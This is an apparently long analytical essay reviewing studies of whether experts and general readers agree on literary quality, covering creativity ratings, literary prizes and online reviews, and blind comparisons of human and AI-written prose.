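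Most of the drop from 0.72 to 0.56 is random error. Groups of ten students had an average alpha of 0.53, so if their underlying correlation with the experts is 0.77, we would expect an observed correlation of 0.77 × √(0.53 × 0.924), or 0.54. This is close to the 0.56 that the researchers obtained separately, which is some reason to trust the correction for attenuation.

The quasi-experts were steadier than the ordinary students, but their standards were also closer to the experts'. After correction, the correlation with the experts is about 0.94 for all 41 quasi-experts and 0.78 for the 106 students. (The 2013 paper lists an alpha of 0.99 for the students. This doesn't fit with 0.53 for groups of ten, so the calculation uses the 0.925 from the earlier paper.)

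It isn't clear that literary training made the difference. The future English teachers, who were taking degrees in English, were no closer to the experts than the future elementary school teachers, who were not. The closest group had studied creativity, which was what the researchers asked everyone to rate. The quasi-experts may also have read more carefully than the ordinary students, because they received a small payment while the students received course credit. The correction would remove most of the random error from careless reading, but skimming could also lead many readers to miss the same things, and the correction would not remove that shared error.

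Talented young writers' ratings were close to those of experts on poems as well as stories. Kaufman, Gentile and Baer (2005), in *Do Gifted Student Writers and Creative Writing Experts Rate Creativity the Same Way?*, recruited eight high-school students from the creative writing programme of the New Jersey Governor's School of the Arts, which accepts about 10% of applicants. The students and 13 experts (writers, teachers and psychologists) rated the same 28 poems and 27 stories by eighth-graders.

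The students' averages correlated with the experts' at 0.78 for poems and 0.77 for stories, or 0.92 and 0.95 when corrected for attenuation. In both cases, the students agreed more with the professional writers than with the teachers or the psychologists. This did not surprise the researchers, since the students hoped to become writers. But the samples were small, and with 28 poems the confidence interval around 0.78 runs from about 0.57 to 0.89. The students had also applied to a writing programme and got in, so we can't tell whether they had learned the writers' standards or already shared them.

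On the same eighth-grade stories, the writers' ratings correlated with the teachers' at 0.69, close to the 0.71 between the published writers and the 106 students. But there were only four writers and four teachers. Based on the alpha of 0.88 for all 13 experts, the average of four has a reliability of about 0.69, so we would expect a correlation of 0.69 even if writers and teachers had the same underlying tastes. The averages for the 106 students and ten published writers were much more reliable, and most of the difference between them was real.

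### A crowd that preferred the amateurs

In the studies so far, the crowd and the experts at least leaned in the same direction. Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2015), in *Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation*, found a crowd that leaned the other way. They collected 90 short contemporary poems in three equal groups. The first 30 came from *Poetry*, a prestigious American magazine. Another 30 came from small online magazines that pay $5 to $10 for a poem. The rest came from the beginners' section of a critique forum, and the researchers left out any poem that a moderator had praised. (A moderator called one of the poems "dreadfully bad beginner's doggerel".)

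American workers on the crowdsourcing site Crowdflower rated the poems by agreeing or disagreeing with statements about them. Each poem received 20 responses to each of four questionnaires. The table shows some of the average scores, which could range from −4 to +4.

| What readers rated | *Poetry* | Small magazines | Beginners' forum | Correlation with venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the poem | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.40 | −0.33 |
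| Skill of the author | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.40 | −0.35 |
| Liking for the poem | 0.78 | 1.14 | 1.54 | −0.45 |
| Novelty of the poem | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

The correlations come from *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025), which used the same poems to test language models. They are rank correlations, which compare the order of the poems and not the exact scores. The crowd's ratings of quality had a correlation of −0.33 with venue. The correlation of 0.38 given in the abstract for the "best human non-expert evaluation" is for novelty, so it isn't evidence that the crowd and the editors agreed, even weakly, about which poems are good.

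Lamb and colleagues added test questions and bonuses to make the workers pay more attention, but the pattern stayed the same. Inattention would have reduced the differences between the groups of poems rather than reversed them. The size of the reversal is less certain. When the researchers put the same two statements about quality in another questionnaire, alongside different questions, the correlation was −0.20 and not statistically significant. In the scores for liking, a poem also lost points if it made the reader unhappy, so a sad poem would score lower even if the reader admired it.

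They think readers preferred the amateurs because the poems from *Poetry* were hard to understand without training. To test this, they compared ten children's poems by professionals such as Shel Silverstein with ten that amateurs had posted online. The preference for amateurs disappeared. The professionals scored higher on most measures, but the differences were not statistically significant. This fits the explanation, although 20 poems are too few to show whether readers modestly preferred the professionals.

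### What does publication venue measure?

Sawicki and colleagues call venue a "robust ground truth" for the quality of the poems. They say computer scientists similarly regard papers in prestigious journals as better than unreviewed ones. But the review of 48 peer-review studies found that reviewers of academic papers agree only modestly with one another, so the comparison gives only weak support for judging individual poems by venue. An editor's decision may also reflect an author's reputation, the magazine's style or the need for variety in an issue. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that editors have cultural tastes and biases, and call their own assumption that venue tracks creativity debatable.

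Venue is more informative about whole groups of poems. The editors of *Poetry* had accepted the magazine poems, and the forum poems had failed to win a moderator's praise, so people with some standing in poetry had chosen the poems at both ends of the scale. But no panel of poets rated all 90 poems without knowing where they came from, so we don't know how strongly independent experts would have preferred the magazine poems, and we can't correct the −0.33 for random error as we could with the students' poems and stories.

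The models that Sawicki and colleagues tested did recover the order of the venues. When Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, ranked the poems for quality in small batches, its ranking correlated with venue at up to 0.87. The text therefore differs detectably between the groups, unless the model recognised the poems, which had been published a decade earlier. These may not be differences in quality, because a model could get the same result by learning what poems in prestigious magazines usually look like.

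The poems also show that experts and a crowd can disagree even when the quality of the texts varies widely. Kaufman, Baer and Cole expected a wider range to bring the two groups closer together, which should happen when both respond to the same qualities. By the editors' standards, the gap between poems from *Poetry* and rejected poems by beginners is about as wide as possible. The crowd noticed the difference but mostly preferred the beginners' poems.

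### From creativity to good prose

The judges rated the students' poems and stories for creativity, and the researchers told them to ignore spelling and punctuation in the stories. The corrected correlation of 0.77 for stories could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate for prose quality. It could be too high because experts and untrained readers may agree more about whether a work is original than about whether it is good. The Crowdflower workers found the poems from *Poetry* more novel but not better. In Hekkert and van Wieringen's 1996 study of student art, which Kaufman and colleagues cite, experts' scores for originality correlated with those of interested nonexperts, but their scores for craftsmanship and quality did not. The estimate could be too low because almost anyone can spot clumsy grammar, so including it might have brought the two groups closer together.

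The correlation of 0.77 also comes from stories that amateurs wrote in ten minutes. Some were probably barely stories, and experts and students would easily agree about those. Editors have already screened published fiction, so it contains fewer of these easy cases. If the quality that both groups recognise were spread half as widely among published stories, and the groups' tastes still differed by the same amount, the correlation would fall to about 0.46.

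## Do readers like the books that prize juries choose?

The experiments with students and poets used short pieces by amateurs. Literary prizes offer evidence about published books and much larger crowds, because readers post thousands of online reviews of the winners. But nobody asks these readers to judge the prose in particular.

Kovács and Sharkey (2014), in *The Paradox of Publicity*, compared 38,817 Goodreads reviews of 32 pairs of English-language books. In each pair, one book had won a major award between 2007 and 2011, such as the Booker Prize, the National Book Award or the PEN/Faulkner Award, and the other had been a losing finalist. The winners gained more readers after the announcement, but their ratings fell. The newspaper Dawn put the fall at about a quarter of a star over two years, on a five-star scale, while the losing finalists kept their high ratings.

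The researchers proposed two explanations. One is that an award changes who reads a book. Before the award, most people choose the book because they like that kind of novel, but afterwards many choose it because it won. The other is that popularity itself puts some people off, because they feel less special reading what everyone else is reading.

To test whether a prize attracts readers who are less likely to enjoy the winning book, the researchers predicted each reviewer's rating from their ratings of other books in the same genre. Chicago Booth Review (2014) reports that future winners and future losers had equivalent predicted ratings before the announcement. Afterwards, the winners' predicted ratings were lower. Disappointment with the winning book can't explain the difference, because the predictions don't use anyone's opinion of that book. The prize had attracted people who tend to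 give such books lower scores.

A change in who reads a book can lower its average rating without anybody changing their mind. Suppose admirers of quiet family novels would give one such novel an average of 4.0 stars, and other readers would give it 3.6. If only admirers read it before it wins a prize, its average is 4.0. If they make up 40% of its readers afterwards, the new ratings average 3.76, about a quarter of a star lower.

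When Kovács and Sharkey accounted for both the new readers and the rise in popularity, the negative effect of winning disappeared. This is better evidence for the first explanation than for the second. Predictions based on genre are crude, because two literary novels can have little in common. If they miss part of the mismatch between book and reader, and that mismatch grows as the book becomes popular, its effect will look like an effect of popularity. University of Chicago Magazine's *Reading into reviews* lists a third possibility, that an award raises expectations and so makes readers easier to disappoint.

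None of this shows that juries have unusual tastes. Any famous prize would bring a novel to people who don't normally read that kind of book, even if ordinary readers had chosen the winner.

### A jury of writers and a jury of students

We need to compare prizes with different juries to find out whether the jury's tastes matter. Lagios and Méon (2021), in *Experts, Information, Reviews, and Coordination*, made such a comparison using the Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize. Its jury of ten, most of them prominent writers, awards the prize each November after several rounds of voting.

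Comparing the sales of winners and other nominees would be a misleading way to measure the prize's effect, because the winners were already more popular. They had sold an average of 74,560 copies before the award, against 25,533 for the rest. (This is weak evidence that the jury and the public liked some of the same books, although publicity for the favourites may also have raised their sales.) Lagios and Méon therefore used the jury's votes, collected from its archives and from news reports. A book that narrowly wins is probably much like one that narrowly loses, except that it gets the prize, so if sales jump at the point where losing turns into winning, the prize is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

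The main analysis covered 220 books nominated between 2004 and 2018, 15 of which won. The prize raised sales by nearly 350%, or about 260,000 copies. The increase was larger for books that had sold fewer copies before the prize, and it was not statistically significant for the biggest sellers.

Lagios and Méon then used software to classify the books' reviews on Amazon's French site as positive, neutral or negative. On average, 56% of a nominated book's reviews were positive and 24% were negative. Winning made a review about 14 percentage points more likely to be negative and about 15 points less likely to be positive.

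The prize could lead to worse reviews by raising expectations, or because juries and readers have different tastes. To separate the two explanations, Lagios and Méon looked at the Goncourt des Lycéens, which about 2,000 high-school students award to a book from the same initial list as the main prize. The students' prize also increases sales. If prizes led to worse reviews just by raising expectations, the students' winners should have received worse reviews too, but the study found no effect on their reviews. Lagios and Méon concluded that people who buy the main prize's winners trust the experts, then find the books too far from their own tastes.

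This comparison is the best evidence here that the jury's tastes matter, but it isn't conclusive. The Goncourt is more prestigious, so it may raise expectations more or attract more readers the book doesn't suit. Teenagers' tastes may also differ from a typical book buyer's, but so may those of the Goncourt jury, whose average age was 69.5 in 2021.

The statistical evidence is also uncertain. With only 15 winners, few results were close, so Lagios and Méon had to fit a line or curve to all 220 books, including many that were not close to winning. They checked reviews from before the award and found no significant difference between future winners and the other nominees. But in one version of this check, future winners' reviews were 4 percentage points more likely to be negative, with a 95% confidence interval from about −10 to 19. That range includes the 14-point effect they found after the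 award, so the check can't rule out that reviewers already liked the winners less.

### What a disappointing winner costs

The same economists, Lagios and Méon (2023), found a similar pattern for the Booker Prize in *A Matter of Taste*. They measured readers' satisfaction by the ratings and tone of Amazon reviews. Because the award changes a novel's status overnight but not its text, they could separate the effect of winning from the effects of the book's own qualities. Winning led more people to buy the book but lowered readers' satisfaction, which the economists traced to a mismatch between the jury's tastes and the readers'.

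They also estimated what the mismatch costs buyers in consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays. If a novel gives someone $20 worth of enjoyment and costs $15, the surplus is $5. In the 2023 version of the study, each buyer of a winning book lost surplus equal to 4% of a book's average price, for a total of $135,000 a year. *A Matter of Taste* (Lagios and Méon 2024), the later version, put the loss at 8% of the price but the total at $70,039.

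Oddly, the loss per buyer doubled between the earlier and later versions while the total roughly halved. If books cost $15 on average, the earlier figures imply about 225,000 affected buyers a year and the later ones about 58,000. Both versions show a loss, but its size evidently depends a lot on the details of the model. The loss is small even in the later version, at $1.20 on a $15 book. Because this is an average, most buyers may have been slightly disappointed, or many may have been content while some disliked the book intensely.

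Experts can also lead readers to books they enjoy. Reimers and Waldfogel, in *Digitization and Pre-Purchase Information*, studied how newspaper reviews and Amazon's star ratings affected book sales in 2018 by tracking 10,641 titles daily on Amazon's American, Canadian and British sites. A review in the New York Times raised a book's sales by 55% over the next five days and by 2.8% over the year. They estimated that professional reviews increased consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by $3.18 million, and that star ratings increased it by $35.83 million.

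Nearly every book on Amazon has a star rating, while prominent newspapers review only a few percent of new books, so the 11-fold difference is not evidence that the crowd's judgments are 11 times as good as the critics'. For a single title, professional reviews had about twice as large an effect as star ratings.

In Reimers and Waldfogel's analysis, the benefit of reviews also depends partly on the assumption that the information in them directs people to books they will enjoy. The researchers supported this assumption with individual Amazon ratings, which indicated that people who bought professionally reviewed books did enjoy them.

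Critics might help readers where juries disappoint them because a review describes the book. Someone who hates long sentences can learn from a review, but not from a prize sticker, that a novel is full of them. In the Goncourt study, the prize had a weaker effect on reviews when a book already had many customer reviews for buyers to consult, which fits this explanation. A newspaper review also attracts far fewer extra buyers than the Goncourt, so it may reach fewer people whom the book doesn't suit.

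### Prize books and the average novel

Prize-winning novels can disappoint some of their new readers and still be better liked than most novels. *Measuring Literary Quality* (Feldkamp, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 measures of success for about 9,000 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. Its figures for the two literary awards include finalists as well as winners.

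| Group of novels | Number | Average Goodreads rating |
|---|---|---|
| All novels | About 9,000 | 3.75 |
| Pulitzer Prize | 53 | 3.91 |
| National Book Award | 108 | 3.83 |
| Authors in the Norton anthologies | 401 | 3.74 |
| Authors often assigned in English courses | 477 | 3.78 |
| Bestsellers | 139 | 3.94 |
| Romance awards | 54 | 4.09 |

To help interpret these differences, *Effects of Complexity and Publicity in Reader Polarization* (Bizzoni, Nielbo and Feldkamp, 2025) gives a standard deviation of 0.34 for the ratings of most of the same novels. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, the Pulitzer books' average of 3.91 is higher than the ratings of about 68% of all the novels, and the National Book Award books' average is higher than about 59%. Goodreads users therefore rate the books that these juries select somewhat above the average novel. This doesn't contradict Kovács and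 Sharkey, who compared winners with other finalists.

Goodreads users seem to disagree more with teachers and anthologists than with prize juries. Novels by authors in the Norton anthologies, which are standard textbooks of English and American literature, score no better than the other novels in the collection. The comparison includes all of these authors' novels in the collection, so minor works may pull the average down. Scores may also be lower because some people read these authors for a class, whereas most people who read romance novels choose them.

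When Goodreads users vote on lists of classics or of the best books of the 20th century, their choices overlap with the anthologies and course lists. Many of them apparently recognise a book as important without giving it five stars, perhaps because they rate books by how much they enjoyed them but vote for classics based on their standing.

### Attention is easier to count than approval

Public Books' *Who Cares about Literary Prizes?* (2019) compares the popularity and academic prestige of 439 works of fiction published since 2000. It measures popularity by how many Goodreads ratings a book has, not how high they are, and prestige by the number of scholarly works about the book in a standard bibliography. The table gives the medians.

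| Book's record with five major prizes | Goodreads ratings | Scholarly works | College syllabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nomination | 48,500 | 0 | 0 |
| At least one nomination | 56,000 | 17 | 3.5 |
| At least one win | 98,500 | 23 | 15 |

Nominated books had only about 15% more Goodreads ratings than the others, but scholars had written about them far more often. Winners had about twice as many ratings as books with no nomination. Some books are both popular and prestigious, such as Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*, which had more than 600,000 ratings and was the subject of 239 scholarly works. But W. G. Sebald's *Austerlitz* interested scholars much more than the wider public, and scholars had written nothing about many bestsellers.

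These figures count a one-star rating as much as a five-star one, so they don't measure whether readers liked the nominated books. The books in the sample also don't represent fiction in general. They came from lists of bestsellers, readers' and critics' favourites, and novels that publishers often use for comparison, along with 100 that the researchers chose. Even the books without a nomination were therefore unusually successful, so nominated books might have a much larger lead over the typical novel.

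### Why acclaimed books get three stars

Some famous novels seem to get middling averages because their readers are sharply divided. Aarhus University's *The book only gets 3 stars, but is considered great literature* describes research on just over 2,000 novels with middling Goodreads averages. About 30% of them, including James Joyce's *Ulysses* and Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*, were important or of high quality by other criteria, such as being taught at universities. Among these acclaimed books, those with more ratings also had more divided ratings, but the researchers didn't find this pattern among the rest.

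The Pulitzer books did better than average, so the 30% figure doesn't mean that acclaimed books usually get middling ratings. Divided ratings aren't a reliable sign of literary merit either. The same research lists Ayn Rand's *The Fountainhead* and the Christian thriller *Left Behind* among the polarising books, and attributes their divided ratings to politics and ideology.

Bizzoni and colleagues looked for causes in the writing by comparing the complexity of 7,939 novels with the spread of each novel's ratings. Their measures of complexity included sentence length, the ratio of nouns and adjectives to verbs, and how difficult the next word was for a language model to predict.

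Novels with less predictable prose had slightly more divided ratings, with a correlation of 0.13. Among 591 novels with some mark of prestige, such as a major prize nomination or a place in a classics series, the correlation was 0.26. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how divided readers were. Difficult prose may divide readers somewhat, but many other things do too. Difficult novels may also have difficult subjects, and the correlations don't show whether readers objected to the prose or the subject.

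### Readers know what "literary" means

Goodreads combines overall quality and literary quality in one star rating, but a Dutch survey asked readers to score them separately. *Literary quality in the eye of the Dutch reader* (Koolen, van Dalen-Oskam and colleagues, 2020) reports on the National Reader Survey of 2013, in which almost 14,000 people rated recent novels from 1 to 7 on each measure.

The respondents agreed more than the researchers had expected about which novels were highly literary, but less about which ones were good to read. Someone might consider a novel very literary without enjoying it, or love a thriller without considering it literary. Much of the apparent conflict between critics and the public could arise because juries judge literary achievement while readers rate their enjoyment. The two groups can then reach different verdicts without disagreeing about either quality.

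This agreement among readers didn't necessarily come from reading the books. Respondents also rated novels they hadn't read, and must have based those ratings on things such as the author's reputation, the genre or the cover. But the text evidently matters too. The Riddle of Literary Quality, the research project behind the survey, found that the frequencies of words in the novels could explain most of the variation in their literary ratings. Word frequencies differ between genres, though, so they could predict the ratings partly by distinguishing romances, which readers consider less literary, from other novels.

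Readers also tended not to regard novels by women as having high literary quality, according to The Riddle of Literary Quality's *The Riddle in PLOS One*. The Booker juries favoured male voices in choosing winners, so the public and the experts may sometimes agree because they share a prejudice rather than because both have recognised good prose.

### Why ratings can't isolate a disagreement about prose

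Readers choose the books they rate, so the averages for different kinds of novel come from different people. Prizewinning romances have the highest average in the table of novels, at 4.09, but the people who rate romances are mostly people who like them. If everyone who rated *Ulysses* also had to rate a prizewinning romance, and everyone who rated the romance had to rate *Ulysses*, both averages might drop. We can't tell from the existing ratings which book would then have the higher average.

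Rosenbusch and Korthals analysed 624,320 book reviews and found that reviews reflected the reviewer much more than the book. A book's average rating did little to predict whether a randomly chosen reader would enjoy it. Experienced reviewers agreed with one another only a little more than casual readers did. With tastes this varied, a quarter-star difference between two books can easily come from who read them.

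Even in a fair comparison of readers, a low rating for a winning novel would not show that readers and judges disagree about its prose. A reader who gives a prizewinner two stars may have found the prose beautiful but the plot dull, disliked a cruel narrator, or expected something better from a Booker winner. The jury's choice is just as hard to interpret, because judges also consider subject and originality, and sometimes settle on a compromise.

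Goodreads reviewers aren't a neutral sample of the public either. In *Who Decides What is Read on Goodreads?*, Hu, Diesner and colleagues (2025) identified 331,211 reviews whose writers disclosed an incentive, and found that such reviews had become more common. The true number is probably higher, since some reviewers may not disclose incentives. The researchers warn that publishers and Goodreads itself help shape what appears on the site, so the reviews don't directly represent what readers think.

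If sponsored reviews are unusually kind and appear mostly around publication, a book's rating will tend to fall later as other readers review it. This alone probably doesn't explain Kovács and Sharkey's results, because the losing finalists' ratings should have fallen similarly, but they held fairly steady. Sponsored reviews are a bigger problem when researchers compare heavily promoted books with books that had little promotion, or treat a Goodreads average as the opinion of ordinary readers.

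Researchers could test directly whether experts and readers disagree about prose by showing both groups the same passages from winners and losing finalists, without the authors' names or any mention of a prize, and asking which are better written.

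## Which do experts and general readers prefer, human or AI prose?

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a blind test much like this, except that their readers chose between human and AI prose. Twenty-eight MFA writers imitated 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Ernest Hemingway. For each passage, a writer received 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of one scene, and wrote that scene in up to 450 words. The writers chose which authors to imitate, earned $75 a passage and could take as long as they liked. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human passages.

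Three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages from the same instructions. The researchers paired each human passage with an AI passage about the same scene. Three of the MFA writers and 19 general readers judged each pair without knowing which passages came from AI. They chose the passage that was better written. In a separate question, they also saw the real author's version and chose the passage that was closer to it in style and voice.

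The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the books of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the model to turn the description back into the author's words. They left the passage that the writers were recreating out of the training data. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with each of the three human passages for that author. Three experts and 21 general readers judged each of the 90 pairs. In total, readers made 10,920 judgments, including 1,440 by experts.

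The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage.

| Source of the AI passage | Better written: experts | Better written: general readers | Closer in style: experts | Closer in style: general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% | 38% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% | 17% | 45% |
| All three, prompted | 27% | 57% | 29% | 51% |
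| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

When the models were prompted, experts on average preferred the human passages and general readers preferred the AI ones, but the results varied widely by model. Experts chose the human passages over GPT-4o's and Gemini's about four times out of five. They chose Claude's 43% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 54%, so they may not have preferred the human passages to Claude's. General readers preferred GPT-4o and Claude to the human writers but had no preference between Gemini and the human writers. The rates at which the two groups chose the AI passages differed by 43 percentage points for GPT-4o and 16 for Claude.

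After fine-tuning, both groups preferred AI prose. The fairest comparison is between GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, because the researchers fine-tuned no other model. The experts' preference for AI rose from 19% to 58%, and the general readers' from 62% to 70%. With 516 general readers, the gap between the groups shrank to 12 points but was still statistically significant. Chakrabarty and Dhillon, who used the same experts but only 131 general readers, found no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning.

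### What the odds ratios mean

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios, which make the differences look much larger than the percentages do. A ratio above 1 means that readers preferred the AI prose. On writing quality, the ratios for prompted models were 0.13 for experts and 1.82 for general readers. After fine-tuning, they were 1.87 and 5.42.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When experts judged whether the fine-tuned model or the human writer was closer to the author's style, they chose the AI passage about 200 times and the human passage about 70 times. The odds of choosing AI were therefore 200/70, or 2.86, and the odds of choosing the human were 70/200, or 0.35. The researchers entered every judgment in their statistical model twice, once for each passage, and divided the first odds by the second. This gives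 8.16, which is the square of 2.86. If p is the share of judgments that AI won:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

p = √(odds ratio) / (1 + √(odds ratio))

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means experts chose AI passages almost three times as often as human ones, not eight times. General readers' ratio of 5.42 on quality means they chose AI passages 2.3 times as often. The researchers describe the experts' ratios for prompted models as "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human writing, but on quality the experts chose human passages only 2.7 times as often as AI ones.

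The conversion is exact for the fine-tuned model but slightly off for the prompted models, because the researchers averaged three models' results on a logarithmic scale. The conversion gives 26.7% for the experts' 0.13, but they chose AI prose 27.3% of the time.

### How the experts split

Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases with prompted models, while the table implies 73% for the same votes. The figures differ because Chakrabarty and Dhillon counted each pair as a win for whichever side most of its three judges preferred. Human writers won 124 of 150 pairs (82.7%) and 327 of 450 individual votes (73%). Majority voting makes a preference look stronger because a two-to-one win counts as much as a unanimous one.

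The two sets of results together show how the judges split, because in each half of the experiment only one set of whole numbers fits the individual votes, the pairs won and the experts' kappa (0.41 with prompted models and 0.67 after fine-tuning).

| Experts who thought the AI passage better written | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 75 pairs | 29 pairs |
| One | 49 pairs | 5 pairs |
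| Two | 4 pairs | 17 pairs |
| All three | 22 pairs | 39 pairs |

Even with prompted models, all three experts preferred the AI passage in 22 pairs. With fine-tuned models, the experts were unanimous on about three-quarters of the pairs, and in those pairs they chose the AI passage somewhat more often than the human one.

It's less certain that experts would prefer fine-tuned AI on a new set of passages. The published confidence interval for their 58% is 52% to 64%, which accounts for differences between readers but not for the small number of texts. If we treat the 90 pairs as the sample, the interval widens to about 49% to 67%. Even that is probably too narrow, because each of the 30 AI passages appears in three pairs. The safest reading is that fine-tuned AI matched the human imitators on quality and may have surpassed them. The experts' preference for human writing over prompted AI is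 much more certain, since the same calculation gives AI a share of about 22% to 33%.

General readers agreed little about particular pairs. Their kappa for quality was 0.08 with prompted models and 0.12 after fine-tuning. If we treat kappa as the reliability of one vote, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of 19 general readers a reliability of 0.62, a little lower than the 0.68 for the average of three experts. Still, 2,850 votes are enough to show that the group leaned mildly towards AI, and the lean was spread over most of the pairs. In about two-thirds of all pairs, we would expect between 43% and 71% of general readers to choose the AI passage.

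Unpaid readers also preferred AI prose. In March 2026 the New York Times published a blind quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. People who take a newspaper quiz about AI aren't a random sample either, but their result is close to the 57% for general readers judging prompted models.

### What were the experts rejecting?

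Chakrabarty and colleagues' explanation is that prompted models write in a recognisable style that experts dislike, and that fine-tuning removes it. They ran all the passages through Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-written. It flagged 97% of the prompted passages, one of the 30 fine-tuned passages and none of the human ones. With prompted models, experts were less likely to choose passages with high Pangram scores, while general readers' choices varied little with the scores.

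This is weaker evidence than it seems. Pangram scored nearly every human passage close to 0 and nearly every prompted AI passage close to 1, so any group that preferred the human passages would appear to dislike high scores, whatever its reasons. On a logarithmic scale, the effect of Pangram's score on the experts' judgments of quality was −2.01, practically the same as the effect of AI authorship (−2.02). The scores also can't be used to tell how experts react to recognisable AI prose after fine-tuning, because only one fine-tuned passage was recognisable.

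Clichés are more informative, because readers can see them on the page. The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.1, list possible clichés, such as "My heart raced", in each passage. Two of the researchers checked the lists separately and kept only the phrases that both considered clichés. They calculated the percentage of each passage's words that were in clichés. Passages with more clichés tended to have higher Pangram scores, with a correlation of 0.60.

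For prompted models, clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and the experts' choices, and clichés and two other measured features of style together accounted for about 25%. After fine-tuning, the share for clichés fell to 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Clichés were probably part of what put the experts off, but most of their dislike came from something the researchers did not measure. Even the 16% may be too high, since a passage full of clichés is likely to have other faults.

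The reversal is better evidence than the detector scores that the experts were rejecting GPT-4o's default style rather than everything AI writes. For the 30 living authors, the experts compared the same human passages first with prompted AI and then with a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. All three experts who compared a trained writer's passage about Kant with prompted GPT-4o's chose the writer's. When experts compared the same human passage with the fine-tuned model's, all three chose the AI's, which was the livelier one with the internet slang. GPT-4o was evidently capable of prose that the experts liked once further training had removed its default style.

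But fine-tuning also gave the model a better style. GPT-4o's share of the experts' votes for closeness to the author's voice rose from 32% to 74%. The experts may have liked the fine-tuned passages because the clichés were gone, because the passages sounded more like Han Kang or Margaret Atwood, or for both reasons. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Fine-tuning a model on well-edited prose by hundreds of authors could do so, by removing the model's usual habits without giving it any one writer's voice.

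Either way, the experts had not adopted the general readers' taste. The model was fine-tuned on the work of prizewinning and critically acclaimed novelists, which writing programmes teach people to admire. Its prose then met the experts' standards, and general readers liked it even more.

### How fair was the contest?

The people who judged the passages had also written the human ones. They never judged their own work, but they had similar training and may have shared habits that they took for good writing. This could have inflated their preference for human prose over prompted AI prose, but it can't explain why they moved towards AI prose once the AI was fine-tuned, because the human passages came from the same writers both times.

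Other features of the experiment favoured the fine-tuned model. It had learned from an author's complete works, while the human writers had 20 excerpts and their memory of the author's books. Chakrabarty and Dhillon calculated that fine-tuning used on average 583 times as much text as the prompts. The researchers also generated a new passage when the model left out part of the scene or copied the author's words, and then had ordinary GPT-4o correct the grammar, spelling and "any other awkward construction". The human passages don't seem to have had the same treatment. The writer's version of the Kant scene, for example, contains the misspelling "fanatasizing". Since the question about quality mentioned fluency, small errors like this could have lost the human writers votes.

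The MFA writers were also imitating other authors, which most of them wouldn't choose to do. The result doesn't show that AI writes better than Han Kang or Margaret Atwood, or better than the same MFA writers working on their own stories. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left the novelists' original passages out of the comparison because readers might have recognised them or looked them up.

Passages of up to 450 words are long enough to judge prose by its sentences, imagery and voice, but too short to show whether a voice that is entertaining for one page becomes tiresome after fifty. Neither the human writers nor the AI had to invent a plot, because both worked from scene summaries.

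The AI's success varied widely between authors. When the researchers combined the judgments of experts and general readers, the AI passage's share of the quality votes ranged from 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 93% for Cheryl Strayed. This is only weak evidence that some writers are easier to imitate, because there was one fine-tuned passage per author and seven-eighths of the votes came from general readers. A lucky or unlucky passage could account for much of the difference. The amount of text an author had published had no detectable effect on the AI's share.

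### Poems and Japanese stories

Some early evidence that untrained readers like AI writing comes from poetry. *How Creative is AI writing?* (Asano and Bastos, 2026) describes a study by Porter and Machery (2024), who showed nonexperts poems by well-known poets and AI imitations. The readers were worse than chance at identifying the AI poems. They also rated those poems higher for rhythm and aesthetic quality, which made them more likely to think a human had written the AI poems.

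The finding resembles the one by Lamb and colleagues, whose crowd preferred beginners' poems to those from *Poetry* magazine. A crowd that prefers a beginner to a professional poet may also prefer a machine to a famous poet, without liking machine writing in particular. However, Köbis and Mossink (2021) found that readers mildly disliked AI poems even when they hadn't been told where the poems came from.

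Asano and Bastos's own experiment used readers with more literary experience. They recruited 60 people through Japanese-language writing and literary circles and got valid responses from 58, of whom 62% wrote fiction, were otherwise active in the field or had a relevant qualification. Each person read the openings of 25 short stories by professional and amateur writers, then ranked four endings for each story without knowing how they had been produced. The story's author wrote one ending, ChatGPT-4 wrote one from the opening alone and another from detailed instructions, and the author and ChatGPT-4 wrote the fourth together.

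An ending earned 10 points for first place, 7 for second, 4 for third and 1 for last. The averages per story were:

| Ending | Average points |
|---|---|
| Author and ChatGPT-4 together | 5.8 |
| Author alone | 5.6 |
| ChatGPT-4 with detailed instructions | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT-4 with the opening alone | 5.2 |

Each place in the ranking was worth 3 points, so the best and worst kinds of ending were only about a fifth of a place apart. The collaborative endings did significantly better than those ChatGPT-4 wrote from the opening alone. The researchers found no significant difference between the authors' own endings, the collaborative ones and those from detailed instructions.

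Readers disagreed most about the human endings, which some consistently ranked high and others low. People in later group discussions described the collaborative endings as polished and safe but not very original. Asano and Bastos concluded that AI mainly makes the quality of fiction less variable, rather than raising its average. If so, an average score could hide the most important difference between human and AI writing, which is how many readers love each.

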